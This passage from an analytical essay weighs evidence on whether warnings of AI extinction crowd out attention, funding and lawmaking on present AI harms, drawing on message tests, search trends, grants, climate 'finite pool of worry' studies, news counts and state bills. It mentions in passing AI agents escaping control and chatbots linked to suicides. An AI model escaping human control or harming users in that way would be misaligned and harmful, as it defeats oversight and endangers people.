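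The audience also matters. According to the post that describes the British trial, ControlAI, a small campaign group, used warnings about extinction to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Unlike someone who sees a single sentence in an online survey, a politician can act on the risk directly and can hear a campaigner explain it for half an hour.

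The public may support AI regulation without being persuaded that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more open to specific measures.

### The aims of the groups behind the tests

Most of this research comes from people who want the public to support AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues want to create "policy demand", public pressure that leads politicians to act. They plan to mobilise people around jobs and children, then steer that pressure towards safety testing, independent audits and other rules that could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this approach might instead produce shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

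Social Change Lab has a similar aim. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund proposal for funding its message research, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". Engagious was looking for a convincing argument for "safety guardrails". It also tested a script that was optimistic about technology and found many of its arguments weak, but given its aim, the firm may not have written the strongest case against regulation. At Harvard, Soares helped to analyse how well his own talk had worked.

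These aims would not all bias the results in the same direction. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and wrote partly for people who had joined the AI safety movement because of it, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But before the message test, Seismic's survey had given them reason to focus on jobs and children. Researchers who expect a theme to do well may unintentionally write better messages for it. Independent writers could reduce this problem by drafting messages for every theme without knowing which one the researchers favour.

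A persuasive message can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that news of Adam Raine's suicide may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". If campaigners use whichever messages test as most persuasive, the public may hear most about the harms that make the best stories, and surveys of concern will partly reflect the campaigners' choices.

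## Competition for media attention, funding and legislation

Newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time in session. Extinction warnings could use up some of each even if, as Hoes and Gilardi found, they don't consistently make readers less concerned about present harms. Testing this broader form of the distraction hypothesis requires records of what editors, donors and lawmakers did.

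### The argument that warnings crowd out present harms

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that extinction makes headlines so easily that people give it too much weight, which draws attention away from immediate threats. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders, who profit from AI, lead the public debate about its ethics. Jecker told the University of Washington that most people in the industry need not worry about losing a job or a bank loan because of a sexist or ableist algorithm. The group wants people to take extinction risk seriously alongside bias, misinformation, threats to privacy, the displacement of creative work and the falsehoods that chatbots produce.

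Their evidence that extinction has displaced these subjects is weak, because they measured neither news coverage nor spending. They cite a Stanford University report that found that, between 2014 and 2022, authors with industry ties produced 71 percent more publications on AI ethics than academics did. That figure shows who wrote the publications but not which subjects they covered, and an industry researcher may well write about bias.

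The best evidence from Jecker and colleagues concerns money. They cite the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They report his admission that giving priority to the distant future means moving resources from present problems to preventing existential catastrophe. But his example of a present problem is global poverty, so charities that fight malaria might lose funding, rather than groups that study biased algorithms.

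They also cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58 percent said AI tools could entrench bias and 55 percent said they could make fraud easier. Present harms therefore still troubled many scientists in the year of the extinction statement. But the poll is only weak evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract from those harms, because it was about the use of AI in science, and respondents had little reason to bring up extinction.

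Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that some months later, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

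The sequence is suggestive, but officials can add extinction to a list of risks without removing discrimination. ChatGPT also came out between the 2021 document and the speech, which gave officials other reasons to revise their lists. Someone who feared extinction would normally want a stronger law, so the weakening of the AI Act may have had more to do with business interests than with distraction.

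### What would count as displacement

Extinction warnings displace a present harm if that harm gets less attention, money or legislative time than it would have without the warnings. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so simple trends are hard to interpret.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers ran 100 articles a month about biased algorithms before the warnings about extinction and 150 afterwards. If the arrival of ChatGPT alone would have raised the number to 180, the warnings displaced 30 articles a month, but if it would have raised the number to 130, the warnings added 20. The observed counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which happened. Shares can mislead in the other direction. If all AI coverage doubled from 1,000 articles to 2,000, the share about bias fell from 10 percent to 7.5 percent even though the number of articles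 about it rose.

A sudden event that raises interest in extinction for reasons unrelated to the present harms would be a better test of competition than trends are. So would a fixed quantity, such as a donor's annual budget or the agenda of a one-day meeting, where one item visibly takes the place of another.

Concern about AI extinction may also draw attention away from issues unrelated to AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers, argues that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to. It mainly warns that a focus on AI extinction would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. A newspaper that hires an AI reporter to cover extinction may end up publishing more articles about biased algorithms and fewer about the environment.

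### Five indicators from 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher writing for effective altruists examined whether attention to existential risk had reduced the attention or resources going to present harms. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, concluded that it probably had not. The analysis used five indicators, none of which was meant to settle the question alone.

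President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The executive order is better evidence of political attention to these issues, because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time.

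The British government's AI Safety Summit that November suggests that there can be a trade-off, because its agenda was fixed. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments could deal best with present harms. If they did, the summit took little attention away from those harms.

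The second indicator was Google searches. The researcher compared search interest before and after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023, then estimated how much of the change was due to interest in existential risk. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for each topic usually vary.

| Search topic | Change after spring 2023 | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) |
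|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) |

Searches for copyright rose more than for any other topic, yet the estimate suggests they would have risen further without the interest in existential risk. A rising trend is therefore weak evidence that a topic did not lose attention to existential risk. Of the 14 topics in the full analysis, two show a clear negative effect, two a clear positive one and ten no clear effect. The researcher named only copyright as a possible exception to the reassuring overall result, but the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero.

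All these estimates assume that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives searches for both existential risk and the other topic, which the researcher admitted is not true. For example, a single article quoting Bender on why extinction talk is hype would lead readers to search for both.

The third indicator, Twitter followers, has a similar problem. Critics of extinction warnings gained followers at least as fast during the wave of coverage as before it, and Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden increase. These critics may have attracted followers by arguing about extinction, in which case their larger audience was not necessarily paying attention to what they said about wage theft or wrongful arrests.

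Grants to two groups that work on AI's present harms grew between 2021 and 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount rose from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million. The Distributed AI Research Institute got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023, so its yearly amount rose by about two-thirds. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

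These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and both foundations in the comparison already supported this kind of work. A donor undecided between funding work on bias and work on extinction would be a better test, but a list of grants to groups that study bias leaves out any donor who chose extinction.

The fifth indicator was environmentalism, where people seldom say that warnings of climate catastrophe distract from habitat loss. The researcher doubted that this was very reassuring, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably deserved more of the attention that climate change received. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen, but it might have fallen faster with more attention.

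All of this evidence comes from the first months after the extinction statement, so it can't rule out a slower effect on budgets or laws.

### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to test the "finite pool of worry", the idea that a new worry displaces an old one. The pandemic suited this test because it began for reasons unrelated to climate policy and dominated the news within weeks. The AI debate had no comparable sudden event in 2023.

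The psychologist Elke Weber introduced the idea in a 1997 book chapter on how farmers and others perceive climate change. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated four worries from 0 to 10 each time. When the second scenario added a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate, as expected, but less about politics, although nothing about politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. Concerns about AI harms showed the opposite pattern in the Clearer Thinking survey.

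Most studies of the pandemic found that attention to climate change fell as Weber's idea predicts, but worry did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for their own family, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell 56 percent, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

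A falling share could simply mean that people were tweeting more about other topics. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, checked for this on Facebook. Links about climate change fell from 0.25 percent of all links Americans shared to 0.05 percent in spring 2020, and the number of climate links also fell. Sharing recovered temporarily that autumn, during record wildfires in the western United States.

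In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers suggested that people have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. In surveys across 28 European countries, people who feared COVID-19 more were also more concerned about climate change.

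Some evidence points the other way. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a 2025 analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Word counts are only a rough measure of feelings, and people who kept tweeting about climate change during the pandemic may have differed from those who stopped. But surveys also have a weakness, because asking people about climate change reminds them of it.

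The main experiments and opinion polls on AI measured something closer to worry than attention, so they could have missed a change in what people read and discuss.

A lasting loss of attention might eventually reduce worry too. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth addressing. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven concluded that a risk seems less dangerous when people aren't paying attention to it.

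Whether other AI harms compete with extinction in this way may depend on how closely people connect them. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), a conference poster on an earlier stage of the work, Sisco and colleagues report that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy increased. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about it were often also about unemployment. An article about AI agents escaping control might similarly make readers think about other dangers of the same technology, but it is less likely to make them think about a landlord's screening software, which has no obvious connection with rogue agents.

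### What the news covers

News about AI's harms covers economic risks and deception more often than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find and sort the harms in each. Of 16,312 articles that described a harm, 25.3 percent covered economic risks, 18.5 percent covered deception and manipulation, and 13 percent covered discrimination and bias. Existential risks, a category that included loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.2 percent.

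The exact figures are uncertain. About 15 percent of the 1,060 model decisions that the researchers checked were plainly wrong, and paywalls kept many articles out of the sample. Still, if the press had written mainly about extinction, errors of this size would be very unlikely to hide it. The count also gives a front-page story and a short item equal weight, so extinction could have had more than 7 percent of readers' attention.

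The same team found a gap in coverage of one gradual harm, over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries over the same period and sorts harms into seven categories, of which this was the least covered, at 9.3 percent of articles. A year later, more than half of Anthropic's respondents worried about cognitive dependency. Either press coverage had increased by then or people had become aware of this harm without it.

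Media coverage doesn't seem to explain the political divide over extinction either. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI harms and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent, but by September 2026 liberals were more concerned than conservatives.

Because these studies combine almost three years of articles, they cannot show whether present harms received a smaller share of coverage after the extinction statement of May 2023. Splitting the articles by month would help, though there is no clean baseline for comparison. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes earlier research that had already found growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of *New York Times* articles. It also notes that few researchers have studied the public discussion of AI on a large scale.

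September 2026 offers a better test, because interest in extinction jumped within days. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views. A colleague who leads one of the company's safety teams then put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Researchers could count articles on job loss, bias and chatbots in the weeks before and after, as the climate researchers did for COVID-19. They would have to allow for the midterm campaign, which was increasing news coverage of data centres at the same time.

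### What legislators worked on

Many US state legislatures sit for only part of the year, so attention to extinction could displace other AI issues. Bills on frontier models (the most capable AI systems) do not outnumber other AI bills, which suggests that extinction has not taken over lawmakers' time. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states. At least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category of AI legislation.

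Most of the attention therefore went to chatbots, which people already use, after widely reported suicides linked to them. But Illinois also followed California and New York in requiring developers of frontier models to be more open about safety, and added independent audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. This fits the warning that large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones, although a company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass anyway.

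Counting bills is a crude measure of legislative attention, because one long bill on frontier models may take up more of a committee's time than ten short ones on chatbots, and because the categories overlap. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* sorts 2025 bills partly by where people use AI, such as health care or employment, and partly by type of technology, so a bill on therapy chatbots could fit either category. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *five trends in the new state ai legislative session* that legislators often mix several risks in a single bill. It found bills on chatbots, frontier models, automated decisions and pricing algorithms each under consideration in at least a dozen states.

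Committee calendars would be better evidence than totals. A researcher could check whether bills on hiring software or deepfakes waited longer for a hearing in states that took up a frontier AI bill in the same session, and whether they had moved at the same speed in those states before. The US Senate could provide a similar test. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The briefing would take time away from present harms only if the senators would otherwise have spent that hour on them.
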